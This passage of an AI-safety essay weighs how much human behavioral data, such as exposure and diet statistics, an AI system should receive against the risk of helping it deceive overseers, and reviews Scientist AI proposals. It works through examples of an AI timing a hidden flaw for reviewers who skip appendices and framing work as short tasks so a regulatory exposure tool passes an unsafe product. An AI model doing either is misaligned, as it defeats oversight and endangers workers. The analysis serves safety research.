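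An AI could use job-strain scores to look up whether people in its overseers' occupation tend to feel rushed, and guess that its overseers skim long reports. But each score is an average for a whole occupation, so the AI could learn more from how quickly its own overseers reply.

The useful division is between statistics on what people do with things and places, and statistics on how they answer, judge and record. Most exposure data are the first type. The four kinds of behavioral knowledge don't capture this division well, because a rate can describe either what people do or how they answer, judge and record.

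### Are averages harmless?

Population averages don't describe individuals and usually don't explain why people act as they do, but deceiving an overseer means deceiving a particular person. Suppose an AI knows only that 30% of reviewers skip the appendix of a safety report. If three reviewers read each report and their habits are independent, all three will skip the appendix 2.7% of the time, so a flaw hidden there will nearly always be found. An AI that knew each reviewer's habits could wait to hide the flaw until a report went to three reviewers who skip the appendix.

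This defense fails when an AI wants to sway a crowd, because the sender of a million letters doesn't need to know which recipients will respond. It is also weaker if the reviewers had the same training and tend to skip the same pages. In the extreme case, where either all of them skip the appendix or none do, the 2.7% rises back to 30%.

The opposite claim is that a capable AI would rebuild a theory of people from the averages. In the diet experiments, for example, an AI could infer from the effects of messages about fat and fruit that people's reports shift toward what a message recommends. It could then predict the effect of a letter about salt without any notion of embarrassment or approval.

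The rule would fail in some new situations. An AI that had only the rule would expect the same shift on an anonymous form, while someone who thinks people want approval would expect a smaller one. But the AI could correct the rule with another finding, that people's reports of drug use agree better with sewage measurements when honesty has no consequences. With enough such findings, its predictions would come close to those of someone with a theory of people, and an overseer would have reason to worry whether or not the AI represented anyone's beliefs.

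There is little evidence that an AI not trained on human text could rebuild a model of human minds from population statistics today. The experiments on connecting scattered facts mostly used models already trained on human text, and small models trained from scratch did poorly. The rebuilding argument is therefore a good reason to keep tables on how people report and judge away from an AI that is meant to know little about people. It is a weak reason to withhold mouthing rates, because knowing how often toddlers put their fingers in their mouths does not lead to a theory of how adults judge evidence.

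### Five places to draw the line

Take the one-year-old from the mouthing example, who picks up a fresh load of residue every 15 minutes and swallows 0.68 micrograms of pesticide per kilogram. Suppose that the safe level is 1 microgram. What the AI would estimate depends on what its developer lets it know:

| What the AI may use | Assumption it has to make | Estimated dose (µg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
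| No behavioral data | The child swallows all the residue on a floor of 15 square meters | 1,316 |
| Defaults only | 60 contacts an hour, each with a freshly contaminated hand | 5.26 |
| Averages only | 20 contacts an hour, each with a freshly contaminated hand | 1.75 |
| A separate module that simulates the order of contacts | 20 contacts an hour, with fresh residue every 15 minutes | 0.68 |
| Everything | The same | 0.68 |

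Under the three strictest lines, the AI would reject a safe product. The errors can also go the other way, as they do for people who eat far more fish than the default. The five lines compare as follows:

| Line | What it protects | What it costs in safe design | Who holds it, or might |
|---|---|---|---|
| No behavioral data | Any thought about people stands out to an overseer | The AI can judge how toxic a chemical is, but not who is exposed | Hubinger's STEM AI comes closest |
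| Defaults only | The AI learns a few fixed numbers and no reasons | Overestimates for most people, underestimates for some, and gaps where no default exists | Nobody has proposed it, but it fits Kumar and Garrabrant's wish for tasks that people specify in advance |
| Averages only | No narratives and no individual histories | Poor estimates for the most exposed people, whose habits go together | Someone who shares Shah's view that human modeling is a matter of degree |
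| A separate module that returns a dose | Developers can inspect everything the module knows | The AI can't notice when people stop behaving as the module assumes | Someone who shares Garrabrant's concern about oversight |
| No restriction | Nothing, so safety depends on oversight or on the AI's goals | Nothing | Shah |

Defaults look like the safest way to include any behavior, but the audit argument shows a drawback, which is that an AI that knows the defaults knows what the regulator will check. Suppose that ECETOC TRA, the European program for workplaces, estimates 40 milligrams of a vapor per cubic meter over a full shift, and the safe level is 10. If the company enters a task of 14 minutes, the program multiplies the estimate by 0.1 and the task passes at 4. A worker who does the task ten times in a shift is exposed for 140 minutes, and the factor for that is 0.6, which gives 24, above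 the safe level. An AI that wanted approval for a product could describe the work as a series of short tasks without understanding the worker.

The separate module seems to be the best compromise for an AI that doesn't already know about people. It can contain diaries and the order in which a toddler touches things, which improve estimates and reveal little that would help in deceiving anyone. The people who run it could correct the diet reports before loading them, so the AI would get estimated doses without seeing the theory behind the corrections. The AI could still extract many averages by asking enough questions, but these would be about what people do in kitchens and on lawns.

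The module's weakness is that people have to keep it accurate. The French miners took their breaks away from the ventilation draft, which the method for estimating their exposure didn't allow for. An AI that received only a dose would have no way to suspect this, and it couldn't suggest moving the fans. People would have to notice the problem and propose changes themselves, at least until they trusted the AI with more.

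### Models that have already read about people

None of these lines matters much for the AI systems that most people use. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, developers built today's leading models by scraping the internet and digitizing books, and there is little hard evidence that this will stop working soon. A model trained on millions of arguments, apologies and advertisements won't learn much about deception from a table of job strain, and withholding the table would only make the model worse at protecting workers.

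In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, pointed out that training on so much human writing makes human-like concepts available to a model, and that these may shape its preferences as well as its knowledge. He described one view that some human-likeness is inevitable and developers should concentrate on shaping it well, though he regards this as an open empirical question. If the view is right, an AI's general knowledge of people could help developers do this, since a model needs a concept of honesty before anyone can train it to be honest.

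Kumar and Garrabrant argued that a developer should decide very early whether to use human models, and either do it very well or not at all. They also suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated environments would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

A few companies are building AI in ways that might give them that choice. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver leads, is valued at $5 billion and wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes its recent hiring. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM" and says it is building "superlearners" through reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. If such a system learned mainly in simulated worlds,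 it would start out knowing far less about people than a language model does, and its developers would have to decide whether to give it the diaries and the poison center narratives.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to make AI safe by removing its goals instead of its knowledge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities and explain evidence without acting in the world. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define the scope of the system's world model, which "may include the human social and mental world".

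In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want a model that explains everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". They see two problems with training on human text: the model learns how people pursue goals through language, and some of what people write is false. Their remedy is to record who made each claim and when. For example, "The Earth is flat" is recorded as something a certain person wrote in a certain year. More flat-Earth text then improves the model's understanding of the people who write it without making the model more likely to agree with them.

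Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish "communication acts" from direct measurements. Diet surveys contain both. A woman's report that she ate salad is a communication act, and the result of her doubly labelled water test is a measurement. To estimate what she really ate, their predictor would have to work out how and why people misreport. Bengio and colleagues accept this, writing that nobody can observe beliefs and intentions directly, so the best one can generally do is infer how probable they are. Because they would not start from a pre-trained language model, they could have left people out, but they chose to have the predictor cover human planning and deception.

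The predictor's safety is supposed to come from its training, which never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The limit holds only if C stays bounded. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that both R and C are small.

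Hubinger's discussion of a related proposal suggests that it may be impossible to separate modeling people from the goal-seeking that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid, because a model that can answer "what is the best action for this person?" probably has to search for the best action itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal-seeker would have to distort many safety predictions in a coordinated way to do serious harm, and that training does not help it do so. This disagreement matters more for Scientist AI than any question about exposure data, since its designers have already decided that it should understand people.

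Fornasiere and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, and a predictor that understands deception would be useful to a swindler. They would therefore bar public users from asking about the behavior of agents and use another copy of the system to filter out such questions. Read strictly, that rule would stop an exposure assessor from asking how many hours six-year-olds in Ohio spend outdoors.
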